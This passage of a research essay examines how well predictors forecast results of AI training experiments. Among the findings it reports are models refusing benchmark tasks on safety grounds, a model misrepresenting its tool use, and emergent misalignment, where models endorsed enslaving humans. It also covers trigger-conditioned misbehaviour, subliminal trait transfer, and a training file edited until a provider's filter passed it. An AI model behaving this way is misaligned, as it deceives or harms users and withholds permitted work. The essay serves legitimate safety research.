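The first two results come from Ilyas and Engstrom. In their tests, the best competing methods scored 0.25 on the image classifier and no better than chance on Gemma-2B. The next two results come from *MathaMAGICal* (2026). On the 86-million-parameter model, the numbers in the backward calculation grew so large that the calculation broke down. Even after the researchers limited the size of those numbers, the calculation had little predictive value.

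*MathaMAGICal* also reports that rankings of individual blocks of training data did not carry over to another random seed, batch size or optimizer (the rank correlation was at most 0.09), while patterns in whole families of data did. So a laboratory could use such a method to ask whether examples of flattery in general make a model sycophantic, but a list of the worst individual examples may hold for only one training run.

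The GPT-2 result comes from Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They show that random variation between training runs lowers the score even for a perfect method. If λ is the variance caused by randomness divided by the variance caused by the data, and researchers average R retrained models per subset, the measured correlation is the true one divided by

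$$\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}$$

On an image-classification task, λ was 3.43. With one retrained model per subset, a method's measured correlation would be less than half of what it would be without noise, and with five it would be 77%. On the GPT-2 task, λ was 0.39, so removing the noise would raise the score only from 0.46 to about 0.48. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from the influence functions. The GPT-2 test was also harder than the ones on which MAGIC did well, because it removed half of the data instead of 1% and required predictions of the average over several seeds.

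Adding up the effects of separate examples also causes errors. If the data contain two copies of the same warning, removing either one may change nothing, even though removing both changes a lot. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) measures how much such interactions can matter on a task with eight groups of data. Predictions made directly from the combination of groups had a correlation of 0.738 with the results of actual retraining. Reducing the same predictions to one score per group and adding the scores lowered the correlation to 0.386.

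All of these tests remove data, whereas the sycophancy comparison adds a reward for approval to the training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom's kind of gradient can in principle apply to any choice made before training, including the weight on that reward, but high scores for removing 1% of the data would not show that it works for changes to the reward.

### Scoring an explanation by what it forecasts

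Interpretability researchers also want to describe in words what a component does. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced a way to score such descriptions using forecasts. GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activation on each word, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. Given only this explanation and a passage, GPT-4 then forecast the activation on each word. The score measured how well these forecasts matched the real activations.

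Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "We flew from Paris to Tokyo" are 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 and 6. Under the explanation "city names", a simulator might predict 0, 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the real values. Under the explanation "capitalised words", it would also predict 10 for "We", and the correlation would drop to 0.70. The result depends on the passage. If "we" had appeared in lowercase in the middle of the sentence, the two explanations would have scored the same.

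OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 and found that they were worse than those written by people. It acknowledged in its announcement (reposted by AI Singapore, 2024) that the "vast majority" scored poorly. Scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its explanations, and when a larger model wrote the explanations.

Later researchers moved from neurons to features, which are directions in the activations that a separately trained network extracts. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to explain a feature when given its direction as input. For features the models had not seen in training, the best explanations scored about 0.45 on average. The published labels, which had served as the training examples, scored 0.43, and copying the label of the most similar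 known feature scored 0.34. The score is the correlation between forecast and actual activations, so at 0.45 the forecasts account for only about a fifth of the variation in activations. The simulator's mistakes also lower the score, so some of these explanations may be better than their scores indicate.

A high score shows that an explanation matches when a feature is active, but not that the feature affects the model's answers. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) draws the same distinction for probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations. A probe can show that a network contains some information, but not that the network uses it. A feature might have an excellent explanation even if no later layer reads it, so researchers still need to patch the feature or estimate the effect of patching it.

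### Forecasting from a description

Attribution patching and influence functions use the network's weights. A predictor that answers questions in words may receive only a description such as "head 11 in layer 4 attends to repeated words". The resulting loss of accuracy is hard to measure, but a study of activation steering gives some indication of its size.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it writes, for example to make its answers more concise. It often changes other behaviour too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers can forecast these side effects without steering the model. They studied 67 behaviours in three language models of 4 to 12 billion parameters. To measure the actual effects, they steered each model towards one behaviour at a time, generated about 128,000 answers per model, and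 had another language model rate every answer for all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect.

The forecasting method uses only answers produced without steering. It learns from their activations how a change in one layer affects a later one, and which patterns in the later layer go with each behaviour. It then calculates how a steering direction would change the later layer and which behaviours it would raise or lower. The table shows the average rank correlation between the forecast and measured side effects of steering directions that were new to the method.

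| Basis of the forecast | Correlation across the three models |
|---|---|
| Similarity between the written descriptions of the behaviours | 0.07–0.10 |
| Similarity between the steering directions | 0.14–0.28 |
| Ong and colleagues' method | 0.35–0.39 |
| Measured side effects of the most similar direction | 0.47–0.52 |
| Agreement between two halves of the measurements | 0.83–0.91 |

The written descriptions were almost useless, while activations helped considerably. But the description-based forecast only compared the wording of two texts. It didn't use a capable language model to reason about how one behaviour might affect another, so a good predictor could do better than 0.10 from the same descriptions.

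Even the best forecast that used only unsteered answers was far less accurate than the measurements allowed. When Ong and colleagues steered the model and applied the same pattern detectors to the real change in activations, the correlations were 0.33 to 0.45, hardly better than the forecast. The forecasting errors therefore came mostly from detecting the behaviours and less from calculating how the change travelled through the network.

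The method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it forecast to be largest, while always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. The direction is hard to guess from general knowledge because it can depend on which behaviour the researchers steer. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. As a safety check, researchers often compare a steering direction with the model's refusal direction and assume that steering will leave refusals alone if the two are very different. However, the similarity between the two directions had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal.

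Li and colleagues tested language models more directly by training them to predict the results of activation patching. Given a prompt, a location in the network, and the activation that the researchers would insert there, the model had to predict whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be. A model trained to predict its own patching results generally did better than other models trained to predict them. Similarly, in the work on features, Llama-3.1-8B's explanations of its own features matched the published labels better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B's explanations of the same features, but aligning the two models' activations first removed most of the gap.

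This is awkward for Scientist AI because its predictor would be a different network from the model under study and would receive statements instead of activations. Developers could train it to also accept activations, as Li and colleagues did, but they would probably need to repeat this training for each new model.

Alternatively, the scaffold could calculate the estimate first and include it in the question. The output of an executed program counts as a fact under the rules of contextualization, and an attribution-patching script is much easier to read than the network. The predictor would then only have to judge how far to trust the estimate. In Zhang and Wang's results for Pythia-410M, the reliability score flagged 40% of the components, and 36% of those had errors above 50%. The flags caught 89% of all such errors, so only about 3% of the unflagged components had one. Given these rates,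 a predictor could convert an estimate into a probability that removing a head would cut M by more than half, at least for models where somebody has measured the error rates.

The calculations also need a trained network. Attribution patching requires the finished weights, and MAGIC requires a complete training run before it can predict how a different selection of data would have changed the outcome. A laboratory that has two training recipes and has run neither can only forecast the results from the recipes' descriptions.

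## Alignment findings that surprised researchers

The forecasting studies so far have tested predictions of quantities that researchers had already chosen to measure, such as a loss, a competition score or the effect of removing a component. Some of the best-known findings in alignment research concern behaviour that nobody had set out to measure. These findings are a harder test for a predictor because it answers only the questions that someone submits.

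### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In early 2025, Jan Betley of the non-profit Truthful AI and his colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the models learned to write insecure code, but they also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and gave a poisoned muffin recipe to a user who was fed up with their husband. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

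After the extra training, GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. Without it, the model almost never did. A follow-up study found that models trained instead on bad medical or financial advice, or on extreme sports, gave malicious answers up to 40% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured 27% to 35% for three models of this kind.

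In the control experiments, models trained on secure code stayed aligned, as did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. If the training data contained insecure code only after a trigger, the models misbehaved only when the trigger was present.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. It mixed the real results into a long list of other plausible ones, and the respondents judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising overall, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the paper, quotes the posts in which Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI, described the survey.

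The survey is good evidence against people who called the finding obvious after reading it. It has two weaknesses as a forecasting test. Respondents rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, so "highly surprising" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. The list also included the real results, so respondents only had to judge the idea, not come up with it themselves.

To forecast that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code would bring out other kinds of harm, a predictor would have needed to know that the network links them closely enough for training on one to bring out the rest. OpenAI researchers later proposed that a model learns many personas from its original training text and that the insecure code amplifies a malicious one. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning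 could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. A predictor that receives only text would not have those activations.

*Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in misalignment research, reports that 4.5% to 5.9% of models' coherent answers were misaligned after training on harmless but unusual tastes. An earlier study had found a rate of 4.0% in open models trained on insecure code. General knowledge about malicious data would not have been enough to predict the newer result, because the tastes were harmless.

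### A preference passed on through numbers

Later in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They train a "student" model on these numbers. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers with enthusiasm for cats. The effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

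Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass between models that had started training from different initial weights, and they gave a theoretical argument for why a shared start matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and a little training then changes the teacher's by Δ. On any data, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its own weights change by

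$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

The overlap between the two changes is then

$$\Delta \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the data are about. If the teacher's change was one small training step on some task, the student also gets better at that task or stays the same.

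This derivation takes a few lines and needs no experiment. A predictor that could do it should have given subliminal learning a noticeable probability if asked about it and told about the shared starting weights.

Even knowing that the student's step must overlap positively with the teacher's, the AI would not have known how large the effect would be. Suppose a model has only two weights, and training raised the teacher's by 1 and 2. On the number data, the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 1 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is higher by 1. The student's step changes its weights in the proportion 3 to −1. Its overlap with the teacher's change is proportional to 3 − 2, which is positive. But the second weight has moved in the opposite direction from the teacher's, so a behaviour that depended only on that weight would move away from the teacher's.

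The argument also covers only one step from the shared start, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) point out, while real training takes many. And it doesn't strictly apply to the cat experiment, where the teacher is the original network with a prompt in front of it and unchanged weights. It better fits a smaller experiment described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), which uses a digit classifier with additional outputs that nobody trains. The student learns only to copy the teacher's additional outputs on random noise, without seeing a digit or a label, and still acquires the teacher's ability to classify digits.

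Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a starting point. They trained small language models to prefer an animal and had them generate numbers. They then trained students on those numbers and compared these students with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students that preferred the animal more than every control did | Median rise in preference among those students |
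|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect was larger and more frequent when the models shared starting weights, but some transfer occurred even when they didn't. A forecaster who relied on the original negative results would have underestimated the chance of transfer between different models.

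Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, the new data still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of models, but only 5% to 36% in another. A forecaster could easily count the numbers, but would also have to know which preference those frequencies produce in a given network. Researchers still do not know why some traits transfer and others do not, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

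Checking training data for suspicious content does not help predict hidden effects like these. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), keyword and semantic checks forecast no change from such data. A method that uses the network's own representations of the data forecast the right direction of change but underestimated its size, giving a rate of 23% for one behaviour that reached 63% after training. On one model, the method used less than a fifth of the computing time of the training run.

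### A forecast recorded before the answer was known

Researchers explained the first two findings afterwards, but OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the team used these rates as forecasts for the new model after release. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed the forecasts before inspecting the real rates, although the method included an update made after the release.

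The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the forecasts did not beat the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, which was one of the hypotheses the team had registered in advance. They did better on the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation was closer than that assumption for 8.

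Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The predictor lacked information about software and tools, which an engineer could in principle have written into the question. But this is a mild case, because the method samples answers from the finished model. A forecaster with only a description of GPT-5.4's training would have had much less information.

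### Language models as forecasters of alignment experiments

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran the largest test of this kind. They fine-tuned 17 language models on 32 datasets, some harmless and some with examples of a particular fault, and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. This produced over 5,000 forecasting questions about whether training a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase a given misbehaviour. The test questions used the five most capable models, with datasets the forecasting system had not learned from.

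The researchers scored the forecasts by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher rating to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading commercial models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.45.

The researchers' own system scored 0.80. In it, a language model examines the dataset and writes a report, which a reader model uses to rate how strongly the data push towards the misbehaviour in question and towards misbehaviour in general. A simple formula, fitted to the earlier runs, combines these two ratings with how often that misbehaviour had emerged before and how prone to it the target model was at the start. The system's Brier score was 0.134. Always answering 22%, roughly the share of test cases that showed an increase, would have scored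 about 0.17. When GPT-5.6 Sol combined the same four numbers itself, it ranked the cases almost as well, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant answer. This favours leaving the final arithmetic to code in the scaffold.

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict how training a model to show one trait would change its other traits. Claude could read the test definitions but not the results. Its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the measured changes. Results from running the same training on other models predicted the changes much better (0.71), as did results from prompting the model to show the trait (0.58).

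People also predict experimental results poorly. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers and ten AI models predicted the main results of six safety experiments before they ran. Both were often wrong, even though the researchers included the person conducting each experiment. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), an interpretability study, recorded expected score ranges for twelve simple language tasks before any run. All twelve results were above their ranges, six of them so far above that the study counts those six predictions as falsified.

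These studies avoided leaked answers by forecasting results that did not exist yet or that the forecaster could not see. Studies that use published papers have to check whether the forecaster has read them, which is difficult. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that its memorization check had flagged Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, for a paper from December 2025. The reader doubted that any of the models had memorized the papers and worried more about the small samples.

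Testing a forecaster on new results does not remove every hint. Emergent misalignment was well known by 2026, and Chen and colleagues included a rating for general misbehaviour in their system because narrow training can cause broad faults. Their score is therefore weak evidence of whether a forecaster would have expected the phenomenon before anyone had seen it.

### Would a better predictor have expected these results?

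Some people argue that a good enough predictor, if asked, would have given these outcomes a noticeable probability. Subliminal learning is their best example, because anyone could have made the theoretical argument in advance. For emergent misalignment, *On Emergent Misalignment* mentions that Claude 3.7 gave an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. Betley and colleagues did report it there. But Claude answered after the main result was public, and one correct forecast proves little. Some people also say they expected strange generalization all along. That may be true, but a forecast that something odd would happen would not have led anyone to test GPT-4o's opinion of humans.

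Betley's account in *Finding Emergent Misalignment* makes it plausible that nobody would have thought to check whether training a model on insecure code made it misaligned. The experiment was a low-priority addition to a paper about whether models can describe their own behaviour. OpenAI's system rejected the training file, and Betley kept removing suspicious examples until it passed. Had he used 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, the effect would have been very weak. He then asked the model how aligned it was with human values, although this was not the point of the experiment and he cannot explain why he did it. The model rated itself low, and a colleague suggested checking whether the rating was accurate. The question that exposed the misalignment produces misaligned answers only about 5% of the time in its published wording. At that rate, five attempts would have had a 23% chance of producing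 a misaligned answer, and ten attempts a 40% chance.

Asking the predictor more questions would partly help, since forecasts are easy to get. Hunter and colleagues crossed 24 traits with one another, for 552 pairs, and found surprises that nobody had to guess individually. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect from human psychology. A scaffold could submit every such pair to a predictor before any training. It would still miss a behaviour that is not on the list, for the same reason that expected information gain misses a theory that nobody wrote down.

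A long list of questions also produces false alarms. Suppose a scaffold contains 10,000 questions and the answer to ten of them is yes. A forecaster with an AUROC of 0.80 might flag seven of those ten, along with a quarter of the others. Researchers would have about 2,500 warnings to investigate, seven of which would point to real problems.

Another remedy is to ask a question that doesn't name a specific behaviour. OpenAI registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic, and its later audit found none. Chen and colleagues suggest forecasting whether a dataset will cause any misalignment at all, and testing this by hiding some kinds of misbehaviour from the forecaster during training. Researchers can use the answer to such a question to decide whether a run deserves a wide search afterwards, but they still have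 to do the search.

Rare behaviours are hard to predict under either view, because past data contain few cases. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing it. The predictor might make a good estimate by reasoning from the cause, as it could for subliminal learning. But for calculator hacking, the estimate was 21 times too low even though a team could sample from the finished model.

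A good predictor could probably have led researchers to consider subliminal learning more likely, but there is no comparable reason to think it could have done the same for emergent misalignment. In both cases, coming up with the question was a large part of the discovery.

### What a fair test would look like

People who do not know the results should write the questions and set the grading rules before the experiment runs. The questions should cover both expected and unexpected outcomes, as the Truthful AI survey did, but ask for probabilities. At least one should be about any misbehaviour the others don't cover.

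The results should be unpublished when the forecaster answers. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) does this for laboratory experiments in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine, keeping each outcome hidden until the forecaster has committed to a prediction. For an older finding, researchers could use a model whose training data end before the finding became public. For instance, they could give the Truthful AI list to a model with no training data from after January 2025 and compare its probabilities with the respondents' ratings.

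The choice of score matters more for surprising outcomes than for ordinary ones. Suppose one of the 20 unlikely outcomes on the list happens, and one forecaster gave each outcome 10% while another gave each 1%.

| | Always 10% | Always 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, summed over the 20 outcomes | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Logarithmic score, summed, in bits | 6.2 | 6.9 |

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. The logarithmic score adds up log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The forecaster who nearly ruled out the surprise does slightly better on the Brier score, but the one who gave it a higher probability does better on the logarithmic score. Williams and colleagues used a logarithmic score for their registered hypotheses. A test should also compare forecasters with simple alternatives, such as the past frequency of each outcome or the result of the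 same experiment on a smaller model.

None of this measures how much the list of questions leaves out. To measure that, a second group could study the trained models without seeing the list, using open-ended conversations and audits, and record everything that surprises them. The share of surprises that matched no question on the list would show how much the question-writers had missed. The forecaster's score would apply only to the surprises the list covered.

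The rules must also specify how to treat refusals. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, so only 28 tasks had scores from all thirteen systems. Questions about whether a model will help with dangerous requests could easily trigger refusals too.

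## Deciding when to run and when to rely on a forecast

The best forecasters correctly predict the direction of an ordinary change to a training program about four times in five, but they do much worse on behaviour that nobody was looking for. A laboratory with a predictor this accurate will want to skip some runs and do others, depending mostly on how serious a mistake would be. Forecasts also have a limit that better accuracy would not remove.

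### Why a simulated outcome is not evidence

In the refusal example, run A would move the probability of the one-direction theory from 0.5 to 0.82 if refusals collapsed and to 0.11 if they did not. The predictor gives a collapse a probability of 0.55. A scaffold could skip the run, sample an outcome from this forecast, and update the probabilities of the theories as if the run had produced that outcome.

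On average this changes nothing, because the two possible results balance:

$$0.55 \times 0.82 + 0.45 \times 0.11 \approx 0.5$$

Updating on a single simulated outcome would change the logged probability of the theory to 0.82 or 0.11. If the scaffold went on simulating experiments of this kind, drawing each outcome from the updated probabilities, the probability of the theory would drift until it was close to 0 or 1. Without anyone having run an experiment on the network, the project would end almost certain either that one direction controls refusal or that many do, with an equal chance of each.

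Under contextualization, the output of an executed program counts as a fact, even if the program only samples an outcome from the predictor. But if such a script prints "collapse", the only fact established is that it printed that word. If someone records it as a measurement of refusals, the next predictor will be trained on the current one's guesses as if they were observations.

The scaffold still needs simulated outcomes to score candidate runs, and Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to train the inference machine largely on examples simulated from the world model. They compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page. A program can become superhuman by playing against itself because it learns from the simulated games what the rules imply, but no number of games would reveal a missing rule. In their design, the theories come from observed data, and simulation only helps the inference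 machine work out their consequences.

### What more computation can do

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that the prior and the dataset together fix the ideal posterior, so a predictor approaches it "with more compute, not more data". Extra computation can therefore remove computational uncertainty. In one of their examples, the axioms already settle whether a mathematical conjecture is true, but the predictor may become much more confident once the Explainer proposes a good proof sketch.

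Run A is similar, because the weights and the test questions determine the result. Suppose the scaffold estimates the effect from gradients before anyone does the run. Suppose also, with invented figures, that such estimates indicate a collapse in 90% of the cases where refusals would collapse and in 20% of the cases where they would not. The forecast probability of a collapse then rises from 0.55 to 0.85 if the estimate indicates one, and falls to 0.13 if it does not.

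Those two values also average back to 0.55, so the average alone does not distinguish a useful calculation from a random draw. The estimate is useful because it depends on the real network, and it would agree with the run 85.5% of the time. An outcome drawn at random from the predictor's own forecast would agree only 50.5% of the time, since 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The scaffold can therefore let the estimate change the probability of the one-direction theory to 0.71 or 0.20. The run would change it more, because the estimate is sometimes wrong.

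For a training run, more computation helps less, because chance and missing details can keep even the ideal forecast from reaching 0 or 1. A rough check is to ask for the same forecast several times with increasing computation, for example by averaging over more explanations. If the forecast keeps changing, more computation may help. If it settles at 0.7, the laboratory probably has to do the run to learn more. The check can mislead, because the predictor may settle on a mistake that more of the same computation would not correct.

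### Comparing the cost of a run with the cost of a mistake

Let ε be the probability that acting on the forecast would be a mistake, L the cost of that mistake, and c the cost of the run. If the run would settle the question, it is worth doing when

$$\varepsilon L > c$$

Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the wrong direction for 18% of the ideas in the Kaggle study. If a laboratory used a forecast of that quality to decide whether to scale up a new recipe, and a wrong decision would waste 1,000 GPU-hours, relying on the forecast would waste 180 GPU-hours on average. The laboratory should therefore test the recipe if a conclusive test would take fewer than 180 GPU-hours.

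The value of ε has to fit the specific forecast. The 18% is an average over 269 ideas, and forecasts of large changes are more reliable than forecasts of tiny ones. For an idea with a forecast gain of one standard deviation, the chance of an improvement was about 87%, so ε is about 13% and the limit drops from 180 to 130 GPU-hours. An overconfident predictor makes the laboratory skip too many runs. If the predicted risk of error is 5% but the true risk is 18%, the limit is set at 50 GPU-hours instead of 180. Skipping a run that takes 100 GPU-hours then saves those hours but loses 180 on average.

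The rule also assumes that a run gives a conclusive result, and many runs don't give one. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 895 programs that coding agents had written for 26 machine-learning tasks and matched them in 18,438 pairs. A language model that read both programs and a report on the data picked the better one 61.5% of the time. Running both programs on data held back from training and picking the one with the higher validation score agreed with the final test result only 72.2% of the time.

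For decisions like these, a run reduces the risk of error from 38.5% to 27.8%, so the rule has to compare the two risks:

$$(\varepsilon_{\text{forecast}} - \varepsilon_{\text{run}})\,L > c$$

If a mistake wastes 1,000 GPU-hours, the run is worth about 107 GPU-hours instead of 385. A run no more reliable than the forecast is worth nothing under this formula, although a scaffold that weighed both could sometimes do a little better than either alone.

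The formula measures a run's value only for the decision at hand. A run also produces a record that improves later forecasts, and it may change the probabilities of the theories, so a laboratory that follows the formula strictly will run too few experiments. But a run whose result could not change the decision has no value for that decision, however uncertain the forecast is.

### Decisions about releasing a model

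The stakes are much more lopsided when the decision is whether to release a model. Suppose the predictor gives a 2% chance that a model is dangerous. A score based only on information would rank a test of that question low. But suppose wrongly releasing the model would do as much damage as wasting a million GPU-hours, which is a low figure for serious harm. Relying on the forecast would then lose 20,000 GPU-hours on average, so a conclusive test that takes 500 is well worth running. Even a test that missed 30% of dangerous models would be worth about 14,000 GPU-hours, ignoring false alarms.

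With these numbers, the laboratory could justify skipping the conclusive test only if the predictor put the risk below 0.05%. Checking whether forecasts that low are calibrated would take a very long record. Even 6,000 such forecasts with no failures would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate was below 0.05%, and developers have released far fewer than 6,000 comparable models.

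A forecast of danger is easier to act on than a forecast of safety. If the predictor gives a 40% chance that the model is unsafe, the laboratory can delay the release without further evidence, because a delay usually does far less harm than releasing an unsafe model. A forecast can therefore justify holding a model back for testing even if it is too weak to justify a release. But if the test is itself dangerous or could not detect the feared failure, a forecast may be the only evidence available, and the decision has to allow for its errors.

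### Estimating an average from many forecasts and a few runs

Researchers often want to know an average effect, such as how much a reward for approval increases sycophancy across the range of models, datasets and learning rates that developers use. Suppose a team lists 1,000 such training set-ups. Testing each one takes two training runs, one with the reward and one without, and the team can test only 50 of the set-ups.

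*Prediction-powered inference* is a method for combining the forecasts for all 1,000 with the results for the 50. The original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), describes the idea as using a small set of real measurements to find out how far errors in the predictions distort the estimate, and then adjusting for it. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - f(X_i)\big)$$

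Here f(X) is the forecast for set-up X, Y is the measured result, N is the number of forecasts, and n is the number of set-ups tested. *PERRY* (2025) explains that the first term uses the many forecasts for efficiency and the second corrects their bias.

In an invented example, a team forecasts how much each of 1,000 set-ups will raise the rate at which models endorse false claims, and the forecasts average 3.0 percentage points. The team then trains models on 50 set-ups picked at random. The forecasts for these 50 average 3.2 points, but the measured rise averages only 2.6. The forecasts are 0.6 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 set-ups is 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4 points.

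Suppose the real effects vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the forecasts are well scaled with an R² of 0.49. The three ways of estimating the average then give these results:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tests alone | 2.6 | 1.5 to 3.7 |
| 1,000 forecasts treated as if they were results | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| 1,000 forecasts corrected by 50 tests | 2.4 | 1.6 to 3.2 |

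The interval in the middle row is too narrow because it allows for variation between set-ups but not for errors in the forecasts. Using a million forecasts would make it narrower still, but no more accurate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns against a related mistake at the planning stage. Researchers who count predictions as real measurements overestimate their chance of detecting an effect, and so plan too few real measurements.

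Forecasts reduce the number of runs a team needs because the runs only have to measure the forecasts' average error. If a forecast is well scaled and has an R² of 0.49, its errors have 51% of the variance of the results. A team with a large pool that would have needed 100 runs to reach a certain precision can then reach it with about 51.

Real forecasts are rarely well scaled, so *PPI++* (2023) multiplies them by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the forecasts, and a weight of 1 uses them in full. Opus 5.5's forecasts in the Kaggle study were somewhat too large, and the best weight for them would be about 0.80. At that weight, 51 tests would replace 100, compared with 54 at a weight of 1. For Kimi K3, whose R² was 0.13, using the best weight would reduce the number from 92 to 87. The weight matters most when the forecasts are unrelated to the results. If such forecasts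 varied as much as the results, a weight of 1 would double the number of tests required, while a weight of 0 would leave it unchanged.

The method is safer than the cost rule because it does not require a calibrated predictor. If the forecasts are poor, the team saves few runs, but its interval is still valid. A laboratory can therefore use the method for a new kind of experiment before it knows how accurate its predictor is, and learn the accuracy from the same runs.

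The correction requires a random sample. Suppose the forecasts for the 1,000 set-ups were right on average, at 3.0 points, but the scaffold tested the 50 set-ups with the highest forecasts. The forecasts for those 50 might be too high by 1.5 points. Subtracting 1.5 from the average for the whole pool would then give an estimate of 1.5 points, half the true effect. Throwing out crashed runs can bias the sample in the same way. The forecaster also must not have learned from the 50 results, or its errors on them will be smaller than its errors elsewhere.

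Runs chosen for their expected information gain are therefore unsuitable, unless the scaffold chose them at random with known probabilities and the team weights the results accordingly. Even with a random sample, the estimate of 2.4 points would apply only to the 1,000 set-ups on the list, not to models left off it.

### The highest forecast is usually too high

When a scaffold ranks a thousand ideas by forecast, some reach the top because they are good, but many do because the predictor overestimates their value. Auction theorists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder for an item of uncertain value tends to be the one who overestimated it most. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that researchers have seen the same effect in managers' decisions, and that Smith and Winkler named it the optimizer's curse in 2006.

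*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size. Adapted to forecasts, it is

$$\text{overestimate} = (1 - b)\, s\, \kappa_K$$

where s is the standard deviation of the forecasts, b is how much the real change rises, on average, for each unit of forecast change, and κ is the average height of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve. For Opus 5.5's forecasts on the Kaggle tasks, b was about 0.80 and s about 0.87σ. The next table applies the formula to lists of different lengths, measuring everything from the average idea.

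| Ideas on the list | Average forecast for the top idea | Average real result | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.42σ | 1.14σ | 0.28σ |
| 100 | 2.19σ | 1.76σ | 0.43σ |
| 1,000 | 2.82σ | 2.27σ | 0.56σ |

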